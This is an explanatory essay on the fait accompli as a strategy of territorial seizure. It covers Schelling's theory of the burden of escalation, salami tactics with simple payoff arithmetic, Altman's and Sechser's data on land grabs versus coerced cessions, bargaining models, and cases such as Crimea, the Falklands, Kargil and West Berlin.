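# The fait accompli as a strategy

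## What is a fait accompli, and how does it shift the burden of escalation?

A fait accompli (French for "accomplished fact") is a limited gain that one state takes from another without its consent. The first state expects the other to accept the loss, because the only way to reverse it is to escalate, which means raising the level of conflict, up to war. The gain is usually territory, such as an island, a mountain ridge or a border district. For example, Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014. Argentina tried the same strategy against Britain in the Falkland Islands in 1982, but Britain went to war in response. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out most of the reasoning during the Cold War, chiefly in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of his *Arms and Influence* (1966). The political scientist Dan Altman has since gathered the evidence on territory. According to the Dickey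 Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*, the fait accompli has become the predominant mode of conquest.

Altman explains the strategy with an armed robber who wants another man's wallet. If the robber shoots the man and takes the wallet, he is using brute force, getting what he wants by disabling the person who has it. If he points the gun and demands the wallet, he is using compellence, a threat meant to make an adversary act or give something up (Altman calls this "coercion"). If he grabs the wallet and walks off, betting that the victim will not pick a fight with someone carrying a gun, he is using a fait accompli.

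Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, had distinguished between "taking what you want and making someone give it to you". Brute force works against an enemy's strength, and the enemy's wishes hardly matter. A threat works on his wishes and fears, and it fails unless he cooperates. A fait accompli combines the two. A robber who grabs a wallet needs no cooperation to take it, but he keeps it only because the victim fears what taking it back would involve. So a challenger does not need a credible threat to make the gain, according to Altman's slides for the research firm NSI (2018), though one helps it keep control afterwards.

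Altman defines a fait accompli as a limited gain that a challenger (the side that wants to change the status quo) imposes at the expense of a defender (the side that loses by the change), expecting the defender to relent rather than escalate. The gain has to be limited because a government that is about to lose its whole country has little reason to hold back. The challenger also has to be trying to avoid escalation, so an army that invades expecting to fight and win is using brute force, however quickly it moves. In *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy*, Kofman (2020) criticises American defence planners on these grounds for applying the term to imagined invasions of Taiwan or the Baltic states. Those invasions would be attempts to conquer whole states, which would surely fight back.

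Other writers define the term more loosely. Jackson (2016), in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, includes Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956 and North Korea's small, recurring attacks on the South, and allows that some faits accomplis carry a threat. The drawback is that almost any unwelcome surprise can qualify, which makes cases hard to count. But the mechanism is the same, and Jackson quotes the political scientist Oran Young's description of it: "the initiative that forces the opponent to initiate".

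### The last clear chance

A seizure may leave both armies as strong as they were the day before, but it changes who has to make the next dangerous move. Schelling described this structure without calling it a fait accompli, and he took his term for it, the "last clear chance," from accident law. Either driver can prevent a collision early on, and neither can just before impact, but there is often an interval in between when only one can still brake. The law holds the driver who had this last clear chance responsible for the crash.

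In strategy the same position is a weakness. If both sides dread the collision, the advantage often goes to the one that has arranged the status quo to its liking and left the other with the last chance to stop. In an ancient example Schelling uses, the Greek commander Xenophon placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine to discourage an attack. They could not retreat, so only the enemy could still avoid a battle.

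The argument that a fait accompli shifts the burden of escalation to the defender assumes that both sides have something to lose from war. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) lists the occupation of strategic territory among the moves of tacit bargaining, and bargaining requires some common interest, if only in avoiding a ruinous war. A defender that wants a war anyway will use the seizure as a pretext.

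In a remark often attributed to him, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that West Berlin, which lay inside East Germany, was not worth a war. When someone pointed out that the same held for the Soviet side, he agreed, but answered that it was the West that would have to "cross a frontier". In Schelling's reading, both sides could be equally afraid and the West would still be the one to let Berlin go, because of where the city was. The political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing later applied the point to completed seizures, in a passage quoted in *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021). After a seizure, the former defender becomes the potential challenger and carries the burden of starting the next round of risk. This burden of escalation falls on the side that must take the next dangerous step or accept the loss.

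The burden of escalation is heavy because the defender's task has changed from deterrence, a threat meant to keep an adversary from acting, to compellence, a threat meant to make an adversary act. Schelling, who coined the term compellence, gave several reasons why it is harder. For example, a driver can block a road by parking across it. To make him move, another driver must approach so fast that he can no longer stop. Only the parked driver can then prevent the crash, and he may not have time to start his car.

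A demand to withdraw is also harder to specify than a warning not to advance. "Cross this line and we shoot" can stand indefinitely, but a demand to withdraw needs a deadline and raises the question of how far back the troops must go. The side making the demand must also convince the other that compliance will not lead to a second demand. Complying is also humiliating, because a government that withdraws its troops has visibly submitted and can no longer claim that it never meant to cross the border.

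A land seizure shifts the burden of escalation to the defender, whose soldiers previously had only to hold their positions. The defender must now demand withdrawal to a specific line by a specific date, then do something alarming enough to make the demand credible, while the occupying troops need only stay put. Schelling observed that trying to stop an occupation already under way is partly compellence, even when the defender sees itself as restoring the status quo.

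He also thought the distinction could weaken once an engagement has started and the situation is fluid, because the strategies for taking, holding and recovering territory may then not differ much. The challenger's advantage therefore depends on a period of quiet that the defender would have to break. There is no such quiet if the defender's troops are already shooting when the challenger arrives. This is the idea behind a tripwire, a small force placed so that an attacker cannot advance without fighting it and drawing in its government.

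### Cuba in 1962

The burden can also pass back. In 1962 the Soviet Union placed nuclear missiles in Cuba despite American warnings. Kofman classes the deployment as a fait accompli for strategic position, which he thinks is more typical of nuclear powers than seizing land. In Schelling's account, deterrence had failed because some part of the American threat was unclear or Moscow did not believe it. Once the missiles were on the island, the Soviets and Cubans could wait, and the next overt act was up to President Kennedy. He could not easily begin with limited resistance and then increase it, since any attack on a well-defended island would have been sudden and dramatic.

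On October 22, Kennedy responded by announcing a naval "quarantine" of Cuba. It could not by itself remove any missiles, but it put American warships across the route of Soviet merchant ships, and the warships could wait there too. The Soviet government had about forty-eight hours to tell its captains whether to seek a collision. Moscow could still reach its ships by radio; had they been beyond recall, the quarantine would only have set up a clash. Kennedy could physically have called off his navy, but he could hardly do so in practice after such a public announcement. That left Moscow with the last clear chance to avoid a collision, and the ships turned back.

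Kennedy had recovered something close to a deterrent position against the ships at sea, but not against the missiles already ashore. Getting those out took threats of more violent action and a concession. Schelling mentioned in a footnote that many people suspected the later removal of American missiles from Turkey had been part of a bargain. They were right. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, had privately assured the Soviet ambassador that those missiles would be removed. The quarantine is good evidence that a defender can shift the burden of escalation back to the other side, but weaker evidence that doing so is enough to undo the original gain.

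### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how large a seizure can be before the defender fights. Suppose a defender has just lost a piece of land that it values at V, in arbitrary units. If it fights, it regains the land with probability p and pays a cost c whether it wins or loses. Fighting is worth pV − c on average, and accepting the loss is worth nothing. The defender therefore accepts when

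pV < c, or equivalently V < c/p.

With p = 0.6 and c = 12, the threshold is V = 20. If the challenger takes land worth 15, fighting would recover an average of 9 at a cost of 12, so the defender doesn't fight. If the land is worth 25, fighting would recover an average of 15, so the defender goes to war. What counts as "limited" in Altman's definition therefore varies with c and p. If war costs the defender twice as much, the threshold doubles to 40. It also rises if the challenger digs in and p falls.

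The challenger, however, does not know c. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the defender minds war less than it appears to, so that c is only 6 and the threshold is 10. A seizure worth 9 is safe against either kind of defender, but one worth 15 carries a 20% risk of war.

Suppose that two islands are within reach, one worth 9 and the other 15, that the challenger values them exactly as the defender does, and that it can take only one. Fighting would cost the challenger 14, and it would keep the island in four wars out of ten. Seizing the larger island is then worth, on average,

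0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × (0.4 × 15 − 14) = 12 − 1.6 = 10.4.

This is more than the certain 9 from the smaller island, so a sensible challenger takes the larger island and accepts a one-in-five chance of a war it does not want. If its losses from fighting were 30, the expected payoff from taking the larger island would be 12 − 4.8 = 7.2, and the smaller island would be the better choice. The two options are equal when those losses are 21.

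So a war that follows a failed fait accompli may be the result of a reasonable bet that turned out badly. It may also result from misjudging the odds, as in the Falklands, where, in Kofman's view, Argentina's leaders believed that Britain would not fight. The outcome alone does not show which it was. In the numerical example, the chance of war stays at 20% for any seizure worth between the two thresholds of 10 and 20. A challenger that has decided to run that risk, and can choose how much to seize, therefore does best to take nearly 20.

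### Salami tactics

A challenger that wants more than the threshold allows can use salami tactics, making a series of gains that are each too small to provoke the response that the whole would provoke. Maass traces the phrase to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader of the late 1940s, who claimed to have defeated his domestic rivals by getting them to cut off ever larger parts of their own party, slice by slice. Schelling thought a child must have invented the tactic. Told not to go in the water, the child sits on the bank with his bare feet in it, which does not yet count as being "in". He then stands up, with no more of him wet than before, and starts to wade, going a little deeper and arguing that it averages out because he also comes back. Before long his parents are telling him not to swim out of sight.

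The parents had trouble because their rule had no exact limit, and few commitments between states have one either. No government starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border. Intrusions below some level don't trigger the commitment, and usually nobody knows exactly where that level is. A challenger can look for it at little risk by stopping a convoy or flying over a frontier. It sets a precedent if nobody resists, and if somebody does, it can say that the incident was an accident or that nobody had authorised it.

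In the worked example, a single seizure worth 27 leads to war because fighting over it is worth 0.6 × 27 = 16.2 to the defender, more than the defender's losses from war of 12. Three seizures worth 9 each add up to the same 27, but fighting over each one is worth only 5.4. Even the defender whose losses from war are only 6 would not fight for that, so all three seizures succeed if made one at a time.

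The obvious reply is that the defender can count as well. Maass builds this into a formal model, in which the defender accepts a seizure only if

r > v(i + x).

Here r is the cost of retaliating, v the chance that retaliation reverses the seizure, i the present loss, and x the further losses the defender expects if it gives way. With x at zero, this is the rule used above. If the defender foresees all three slices, then when the challenger takes the first, i is 9 and x is 18. The right-hand side is 0.6 × 27 = 16.2, so the defender fights over land it would otherwise have let go. If the defender thinks the other two slices will either both follow or not follow at all, a probability of about 61% that they will follow is enough to make resistance worthwhile.

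The same calculation shows why the first slice matters most. Suppose the defender lets it go and treats it as settled. When the second comes, only 18 remains to be saved. Fighting for that is worth 10.8 but would still bring losses of 12, so the defender gives way again, and does the same at the third. A defender that could win back its earlier losses in the same war might be able to wait. One that could not has the strongest reason to fight over the first slice, even though the provocation looks most trivial then.

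Reputation also makes a defender more willing to fight. Much of *The Art of Commitment* concerns how American promises depended on one another during the Cold War, when Washington had to react in one place to make Moscow believe that it would react in another. A defender that thinks this way adds the value of its reputation to the value of the land. In the example, if fighting protects a reputation worth more than 6.6, the defender will go to war over a slice worth 9. It may not have to win to protect that reputation. Schelling notes that the Swiss of the fifteenth century gained their reputation for obstinacy partly from the way they lost battles.

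This gives the challenger a strong motive to make each slice look like the final one. The American acquisition of Florida, one of Maass's two case studies, shows how far a challenger can go to reassure its opponent. President Madison sent agents to stir up local revolts against Spanish rule, then used the disorder as grounds for annexing the districts around Baton Rouge in 1810 and Mobile in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson, on campaign against the Seminoles, captured nearly all the remaining Spanish forts, and President Monroe maintained that Jackson had exceeded his orders.

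Spain was losing its hold on much of Latin America and believed that a war with the United States would end its empire, so it ceded Florida in 1819. In exchange, it mainly wanted a firm boundary between the United States and Spanish Mexico. John Quincy Adams, who negotiated the treaty, gave up the American claim to Texas as part of it. Six years later he instructed his envoy in Mexico to raise the question of moving the border further into Texas. In the model's terms, Spain gave up Florida to lower x and got very little in return.

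Slicing does not require a nuclear threat, since Madison and Monroe had no nuclear weapons. But the Florida case does not show that slicing usually succeeds. Maass chose both his cases because they fit the model closely, and Spain was in an unusually weak position to resist in those years.

Schelling was less impressed by the method than many who have borrowed the phrase from him. Uncertainty about where a commitment begins attracts probes, but it can also deter them. A defender that cannot get a reputation for honouring every detail of its promises may do nearly as well with a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable, like a landowner who cannot fence his whole boundary and sets a few booby traps at random. The Korean War, he suggested, may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped would be too small to provoke an American response.

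## Do states gain more territory by seizing it than by threatening?

In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion*, Altman (2017) counted 112 land grabs from 1918 to 2016, but only 13 cases in which a publicly declared threat made another state give up territory. The accepted manuscript, which stops in 2015, has 105 land grabs and 12 coerced cessions. One more year can hardly have added seven land grabs, so the later figures probably also reflect changes in coding.

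In these data, a land grab is a military deployment that seizes disputed territory with the intention of keeping it. A coerced cession is territory that a state hands over in response to an explicit threat of force. Altman left out conquests of whole states, land that changed hands as new states formed, and seizures that nobody protested. Leaving out conquests of whole states removes cases such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, an example of brute force in Altman's *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018). But it also removes some of the most successful threats of the century. In June 1940 the Soviet Union sent ultimatums to Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. All three governments gave in, and the Soviet Union had annexed their countries by August.

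The imbalance arose mostly after 1945. The manuscript counts 75 land grabs and one coerced cession since then, compared with 30 land grabs and 11 cessions before. Nine of the 12 cessions fall between 1937 and 1940, when Germany obtained the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia by threatening war. Outside those four years, explicit threats won territory three times in almost a century.

### What happened after the seizure

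Of the 105 land grabs in the manuscript, 28 were immediate retaliation for another state's move. A government responding to a seizure faces a different choice from one deciding whether to seize or threaten in a quiet dispute, so it is fairer to compare only the 77 initial land grabs with the 12 cessions. That ratio is a little over six to one.

Seizing land was also dangerous, as 28 of the 77 initial land grabs (36%) led to war. The hypothetical challenger in the worked example above accepted a risk of 20%. A comparable figure for threats would have to include the wars that followed when a state refused to hand over territory, which a list of successful cessions omits.

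Many of the gains did not last, as the manuscript's figures on durability show:

| | Land grabs | Coerced cessions |
|---|---|---|
| All cases, 1918–2015 | 105 | 12 |
| Held at the end of the dispute | 52 | 12 |
| Held after ten years | 50 | 6 |
| Held without interruption | 42 | 4 |

By the end of the dispute, challengers had lost the territory from half of the land grabs and none of the coerced cessions, which cuts the ratio of land grabs to cessions from almost nine to one to just over four to one. This is partly a matter of definition, because a coerced cession is counted only once the threatened state has given way, whereas a land grab is counted when the troops arrive, even if the defender later drives them out.

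Over ten years the pattern reverses. Challengers still held the territory from 50 of the 52 land grabs that had survived the dispute, but from only six of the 12 cessions. Most of the cessions came just before or during a world war that redrew many of the same borders. Germany lost the Sudetenland in 1945 because it lost the war. The Soviet Union obtained Bessarabia from Romania by ultimatum in 1940, lost it in 1941 and retook it in 1944, so it held the territory ten years after the ultimatum but not throughout. There are too few cessions from other periods to tell whether land taken by threat is harder to keep or whether the war explains the difference.

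### The threats that failed

Altman's article compares how many gains came from seizures and from threats, but not their success rates, because it leaves out the threats that failed. If states often seize land and seldom threaten, seizures could account for most gains even if each threat were more likely to succeed than each seizure.

Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011) records 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another materially change the status quo and backed the demand with a threat of military force. Of these, 123 included territorial demands. Across all 210 episodes, the threatened state complied in full 87 times (41.4%).

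Sechser gives no separate success rate for the territorial threats. These include demands that an opponent withdraw its forces from a disputed area, so a state could comply without ceding anything. More than a third of the episodes also combine several kinds of demand.

It is still possible to estimate a rough range for the success rate of territorial threats. If they worked as often as threats in general, about 51 of the 123 succeeded, or 41%. If only Altman's 12 cessions count as successes, the rate was about 10%. (His data cover fourteen more years, but this hardly matters because there has been only one cession since 1945.) Both rates are lower than the 50% of land grabs that challengers still held at the end of the dispute. But the 10% figure treats all 123 episodes as demands for a transfer of land. If only about 24 of them were, 12 cessions would also be a success rate of 50%, and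 seizing land would have no advantage per attempt.

The success rate for land grabs may also be overstated, because an incursion that the defender repels at the border, before the attacker takes any land, may not meet the definition of a seizure.

Even exact success rates would not show which method works better, because states choose the method to suit the case. In Sechser's results, challengers that outspent their targets on their armed forces succeeded 36% of the time, while those that spent less succeeded 60% of the time. Nuclear powers threatening non-nuclear states succeeded in only six of 33 cases. These raw rates are poor evidence that a state could improve its threats by disarming. Strong states may succeed less often because they ask for more or, as Sechser has argued elsewhere, because their strength gives the target more reason to protect its reputation by refusing.

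States can also use both methods in the same dispute. Sechser records separately whether a challenger took what it wanted by force after its threat failed, and notes that this matters most in territorial disputes, where a state may fail to gain land by threat and then annex it. A count of gains would attribute such a case to force alone, even though the challenger threatened first.

There is better evidence that threats without any military action seldom work. Challengers that mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres after making a threat succeeded in 81 of 162 episodes, while those that did neither succeeded in six of 48. This comparison also has a selection problem, since a government that cares enough to mobilise may care enough to fight. But it supports Altman's suspicion that researchers have overrated purely verbal demands.

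*Compellence*, a doctoral dissertation (Dziubinski 2004), found that states kept attempting compellence at the historic rate between 1946 and 2001, while successes dropped rapidly and stayed low. The finding covers demands of every kind, so it cannot supply the missing territorial figures. But it makes it harder to attribute the near-disappearance of coerced cessions, and the 75-to-1 ratio, simply to states no longer making demands.

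### Threats that nobody states

Some cessions that look voluntary may rest on an unspoken threat. A weak government that negotiates away a province knows, without being told, what its neighbour's army could do. Spain's cession of Florida in 1819, described above, happened in much this way. If it had fallen within the period, a count limited to explicit threats might have missed it.

Sechser also excludes implicit demands from his data, since a target might fail to comply only because it misunderstood the threat. He thinks this omission matters less for compellence than for deterrence. "Do not invade" hardly needs saying, but a demand for a specific action is hard to convey by hinting. His argument is reasonable when a demand is unexpected, but weaker in a long territorial dispute, where each government already knows what the other wants.

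Private threats raise a similar difficulty, since the published article counts only threats that states made publicly. More than 90% of the episodes in Sechser's data were mentioned in a public news source at the time, which suggests that secret threats are uncommon, though a secret threat that worked at once would be the hardest kind to find. Some unspoken and private threats have surely won territory, but together they would have to account for 74 more transfers to close the gap since 1945.

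The objection is stronger for keeping land than for seizing it, since a credible threat does help a state hold what it has taken. Sechser regards a fait accompli as a kind of deterrent threat, because the defender can satisfy it by doing nothing. He therefore leaves out the 1996 quarrel in which Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on the islet of Imia (Kardak in Turkish), since each side made its demand after it had already acted. A challenger can seize land without coercing anyone, but the 50 land grabs that lasted ten years may have lasted partly because of threats, spoken or not, against any attempt to take the land back.

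### Small islands and empty land

A count of gains gives an uninhabited reef the same weight as the Sudetenland, which had about three million people. Even if seizures outnumber cessions many times over, the count does not show which method transferred more land or more people.

Kofman summarises most of the cases as seizures of small islands, disputes over rugged and thinly populated land, or covert infiltrations of mountain regions. They tend to occur in long-running quarrels between neighbours, often where the border is ill-defined or its legal status is in question. Crimea is an outlier because of its size.

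The data partly support Kofman. Altman's slides list 36 seizures of islands since 1918, or 28 without repeats, which would be roughly a third of the published total. Only one, the Falklands, led to war. If seizing an island almost never leads to war, nearly all of the 28 wars in the manuscript followed seizures elsewhere, and the risk of war on the mainland must have been well above the 36% average.

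Kofman's description fits recent decades better than the whole century. *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War* (O'Mahoney 2024) reports figures from Altman's later work showing that 28% of attempts at conquest before 1980 aimed at unpopulated territory, compared with 60% afterwards. The share aimed at territory without a garrison rose from 31% to 60%.

The territories seized are mostly small, as the theory predicts, but this seriously limits the evidence. Even many successful seizures of empty ridges are little help in estimating the odds of taking a city. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, also find that the material or ethnic value of the land largely fails to explain why states seize such small areas. If challengers often want something other than the land, their behaviour is a poor guide to what they would do for land that was valuable in itself.

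### Did conquest decline after 1945?

The count of land grabs also conflicts with the well-known view that conquest declined steeply after the Second World War because states came to share a territorial integrity norm, an expectation that nobody should change borders by force. The political scientist Mark Zacher gave the classic version of this view in 2001. He calculated that 27% of territorial conflicts between 1951 and 2000 ended with land changing hands, compared with 67% to 90% in earlier half-centuries. Boaz Atzili, who counted only foreign military conquests of homeland territory, found one between 1974 and 2000.

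Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, disputes the size of the decline and the explanation for it. Attempts to conquer entire states did become rare, but attempts to conquer parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. With consistent coding, he revises Zacher's 27% to 59%, only slightly below the earlier range. He also finds that before 1945 challengers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory, whereas today they more often seize a small territory and then try to avoid a war.

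Some of the disagreement comes from scholars using different denominators. Zacher's figure is a share of conflicts, while Atzili divides the number of conquests by the number of states or pairs of neighbouring states. Because there are far more states now than in 1945, the number of seizures per decade could stay the same while the rate per state fell. Atzili also counts only homeland territory, which would exclude many disputed islands.

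Altman argues that a norm against changing borders should have reduced small seizures as well as large ones. Because small seizures of lightly held land have not declined, he concludes that the constraint applies to aggression likely to cause a war. In his words, the evolution of conquest is "a symptom of war's decline, not its cause."

O'Mahoney agrees that the important change concerned war, but thinks Altman and his opponents treat norms too narrowly, as rules that states either obey or break. A norm also affects how states justify what they do and how others respond. Zacher counted Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974 as evidence against the territorial integrity norm, but O'Mahoney points out that no state except Turkey has recognised the Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus, which therefore cannot trade directly with the European Union. He found 21 cases between 1932 and 2014 in which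 governments considered refusing to recognise the results of force, and the refusal persisted in ten of them.

O'Mahoney argues that states adjusted in several ways when war stopped being seen as a legitimate way to settle disputes. They call their wars something else, as Russia did with its "special military operation" in Ukraine, and they turn to smaller seizures. Other governments refuse to recognise the gains, for the sake of consistency. The same change would also explain why formal declarations of war, which accompanied about 65% of wars in the nineteenth century, have since vanished, and why peace treaties have ended only 15% of interstate wars since 1950, compared with more than 70% in the past.

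The move towards empty, undefended land fits both explanations, because a government would pick the same targets whether it feared only the losses war brings or feared condemnation. The disappearance of declarations of war favours O'Mahoney's explanation, because a state that is already fighting avoids few losses by not declaring war. Non-recognition makes a gain less valuable, but the 42 land grabs held without interruption show that it does not reliably make challengers give territory back.

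Altman's 2026 book, *Taking Territory*, has the most recent data. It covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 and lists them all in an appendix so that others can check the coding. An attempt at conquest is a broader unit than a land grab and can include an attack on an entire state, so the total is not an update of the 112 land grabs counted earlier. The book keeps the main claims of the 2020 article and adds that miscalculated faits accomplis set off many of the wars since 1945. Kenneth Schultz, a political scientist who has compiled his own dataset of territorial conflicts, wrote in a jacket endorsement that conquest "never really went away".

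## Why seize instead of threaten, and what stops or reverses a seizure?

In late February 2014, Russian soldiers without insignia occupied Crimea's parliament and surrounded the Ukrainian bases on the peninsula. Russia annexed Crimea on March 18. It never sent Ukraine an ultimatum demanding the territory, although a successful one would have made the operation unnecessary. Altman uses the case to illustrate four possible reasons states seize land without first threatening to do so.

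A threat to invade is hard to make credible. Ukraine might have taken an ultimatum for a bluff, since an invasion would expose Russia to sanctions and isolation, but sending troops showed that Russia was willing to accept those consequences.

Surprise also has military value. An ultimatum would have given Ukraine time to reinforce its bases, block the narrow neck of land joining Crimea to the mainland and appeal for help. As it was, the US Army War College interview *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* counts only one Ukrainian casualty.

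A challenger that only threatens may also look irresolute. If Russia had threatened to take Crimea instead of seizing it, the Ukrainians could have asked why it was still talking if it was ready to use force.

Altman's other explanation is that a defender loses little by refusing a demand and making the challenger prove it is willing to act. If Russia had demanded Crimea as a bluff, Ukraine would have kept it by refusing. If Russia had not been bluffing, Ukraine would have lost the same territory as by complying, but its leaders would at least not have signed it away.

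Altman leaves open which explanation is right, and the evidence does not clearly favor one. Sechser's finding that bare verbal demands rarely work fits both the credibility problem and the suspicion of irresolution. The value of surprise fits the many seizures of land without a garrison, where one platoon sent in time would turn an unopposed landing into a battle. The argument about refusal assumes that the target loses little by refusing, which is true only if the challenger would take no more by force than it had demanded. Czechoslovakia in 1938 and Romania in 1940 faced great powers that could take far more than the province in question, and both gave in. This may partly explain why coerced cessions cluster in those years.

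### Tarar's model

*A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (Tarar, 2016) uses a formal model to examine when a state would seize something it could have negotiated for. In the model, as *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (Hastey, 2020) describes it, a satisfied state and a dissatisfied state dispute a good that they can divide, such as territory, and the balance of power between them stays fixed. The dissatisfied state can open negotiations or seize part of the good. After a seizure, the satisfied state either accepts the loss or goes to war.

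A challenger loses some equipment and reputation by seizing land, so it is not obvious why it would do so. Hastey calls this loss α in his version of the model. Suppose α is 4 and the defender, as in the worked example above, accepts losses up to 20. A challenger that seizes land worth 20 ends up 16 better off. If the defender instead handed over land worth 16, the challenger would do equally well and the defender would keep the other 4. Two governments that knew all this would therefore not need a seizure.

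One way for the deal to fail is that the defender does not know what a seizure would cost the challenger. Suppose α is either 2 or 10, with equal probability. A challenger with the low cost can net 18 by seizing, and one with the high cost can net 10. An offer of 18 satisfies both. An offer of 10 satisfies only the high-cost challenger, while the other seizes 20, so the defender's average loss is

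0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15.

This is less than 18, so the defender makes the low offer and accepts a 50% chance of a seizure. It should offer 18 only if it is more than 80% sure that the challenger's cost is low. The low-cost challenger cannot solve the problem by announcing its cost, because the high-cost one would make the same claim.

A seizure can also occur without uncertainty. Suppose both sides know that α is 4, but the defender would use any negotiations to reinforce the territory. After reinforcement, a seizure would net the challenger only 5, so the defender would have no reason to offer more. The challenger foresees this and seizes at once. The defender would have preferred to give up 17 peacefully, but it could not commit to conceding that much once it had used the talks to reinforce. This is a commitment problem created by the advantage of moving first. In War on the Rocks's summary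 of Tarar's argument, the challenger does not believe that the defender will refrain from preparations that would spoil the seizure or raise its cost. Powell (2006) attributes wars that begin with a pre-emptive attack to the same problem, in which a large, rapid shift in power makes today's deal unenforceable tomorrow.

Both routes are relevant to the standard bargaining theory of war. War costs both sides something, so there should be some division of the prize that both prefer to fighting. The theory therefore treats war as a bargaining failure whose causes need explaining. In the textbook version, war follows when one state refuses another's demand, but a fait accompli can lead to war before either state has demanded anything.

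Altman replies that an accepted seizure is itself a tacit bargain on a new division of territory. One state makes the offer by landing troops, and the other accepts by letting them stay. The political scientist James Fearon has modelled bargaining this way, with one state imposing a division of territory in each period and the other either accepting it or going to war to reverse it.

So the theory still holds, but bargaining fails more dangerously. A government can drop an excessive demand after a refusal, but once it has seized too much, it can back down only by withdrawing its troops in public.

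Hastey extends the model by letting power shift towards the challenger over time. In each round, the declining state can attack or offer a concession, and the rising state can accept the offer, attack, or seize land at cost α. He finds that although seizing land is meant to avoid war, the option to do so makes the declining state more likely to start a preventive war, which can happen before any land is seized. This is because further bargaining is worth less to the declining state when its rival can take land without an agreement.

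He applies the model to China's seizures in the South China Sea and its restraint towards Japan in the East China Sea. He concludes that any shift in power can trigger seizures if the seizing state would lose little enough by them. But the two cases differ in many other ways, so they are a weak test.

In all these models, a single decision-maker receives the gains and bears the losses. Altman and Lee point instead to careerist motives within militaries. An officer may earn a promotion by taking an empty ridge, while the state bears the risk of war. Hastey reports a similar argument that local units or commanders started some of China's more reckless moves at sea without a coordinated policy from Beijing. If this happens often, a defender that correctly judges what the other government stands to lose may still fail to deter the people who plan the operation.

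### When the defender fights

Argentina's military government landed troops on the Falkland Islands on April 2, 1982. It expected Britain to protest and then negotiate, and the United States to stay out. It had some reason to expect this. Britain was about 8,000 miles away, had announced that it would withdraw its only naval patrol ship in the area, and had recently passed a nationality law that denied many islanders full British citizenship. The landing force had orders to avoid killing the Royal Marines who garrisoned the islands, and it killed none.

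Britain fought for the Falklands partly because more was at stake than the value of the islands. About 1,800 people lived there, and nearly all of them wanted to remain British. Margaret Thatcher's government might well have fallen if it had accepted the seizure. Britain also still had the ships it needed to respond. It planned to dispose of some of them, including an aircraft carrier, so Argentina would have faced a weaker fleet if it had waited a year. The junta had intended to act later, but brought the landing forward after a confrontation over South Georgia in March.

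The British task force took weeks to reach the Falklands, which gave Argentina a last chance to withdraw. But crowds in Buenos Aires had already celebrated the landing, so the junta could not easily give the islands back. British troops recaptured the islands' capital on June 14, after about 900 people had died.

Pakistan made a similar mistake in 1999. Its soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan, and occupied mountain posts near Kargil that Indian troops had left empty over the winter. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before, and Pakistan's planners expected India to avoid a large war. India did, but it still attacked the occupied heights with infantry, artillery and aircraft, while keeping its forces on its own side of the line.

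Pakistan had claimed that the intruders were local militants, which made it awkward to defend them openly. Under American pressure, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif agreed in July to pull them back. General Pervez Musharraf and a few other officers had planned the operation, and how much they told Sharif is still disputed. Kargil may therefore also be an example of the problem Altman and Lee describe.

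India's response also shows that a defender can choose how far to escalate, which the simple choice between accepting and escalating leaves out. A defender that can limit the fighting to the seized ground may lose much less by escalating than the challenger expected.

### Tripwires

A defender that fears such a misjudgement can try to remove the doubt in advance. Schelling makes the classic case for using troops to do this in *The Art of Commitment*. The Western allies had 12,000 soldiers in West Berlin, about 7,000 of them American, which was far too few to stop the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die," he wrote, and he thought that their deaths would force Washington to respond. The garrison held a clearly defined area, small enough that any encroachment would be noticed, and it could not retreat gracefully.

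The Western commitment to Berlin as a whole was vaguer. When the Wall went up in 1961, Western governments could interpret their obligations as not requiring them to knock it down, so they left it standing.

In slides for NSI, Altman describes tripwires as often the best tool for deterring faits accomplis, citing West Berlin as a precedent. He has less faith in clear declarations of policy. He also warns that deploying a tripwire can be a provocation, and even a fait accompli itself. The American landing in Lebanon in 1958 comes close to this description. Schelling notes that American troops got ashore before any Soviet move was under way, which made it Khrushchev's turn to cross a border. Choosing whose troops to use is also difficult, since an ally's may not be enough to deter and American ones may not be worth the risks and costs.

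*The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast, 2021) argues that small forces of this kind add very little to deterrence, because the deaths of soldiers may not compel a government to fight. American forces eventually left Beirut after the losses of 1983 and Mogadishu after those of 1993, without a public backlash. In 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 men, and President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation.

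Reiter and Poast also argue that a challenger may attack even if it expects the deaths to matter. Captured ground such as an island or a mountain range can strengthen the challenger's defences so much that the defender decides against a counterattack.

Survey experiments on the first point have given mixed results. Michael Tomz asked Americans about a president who threatened to push out an invader and then did nothing. Disapproval was higher when respondents read that 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found a similar effect in Britain when the scenario included the deaths of four pilots. But these experiments measured how people judge a leader who breaks a promise, and a leader can be unpopular for backing down without facing a demand for war. Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested the tripwire idea more directly, with scenarios in which troops were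 already stationed abroad. Reiter and Poast report that the effects in that study were small, confined to certain contexts, or absent.

Reiter and Poast point out that archives opened since the 1960s have revealed no Soviet plan to invade West Berlin, even as a contingency. If there was no planned attack, the garrison cannot have deterred one. This is a good reason not to treat Berlin as proof that tripwires work, but it is weaker evidence that the garrison was useless, since governments seldom plan for something they have already ruled out. The Soviet blockade of 1948 and the Wall also put pressure on the West without anyone having to shoot at Western soldiers, which is how an opponent would behave if it took the garrison seriously.

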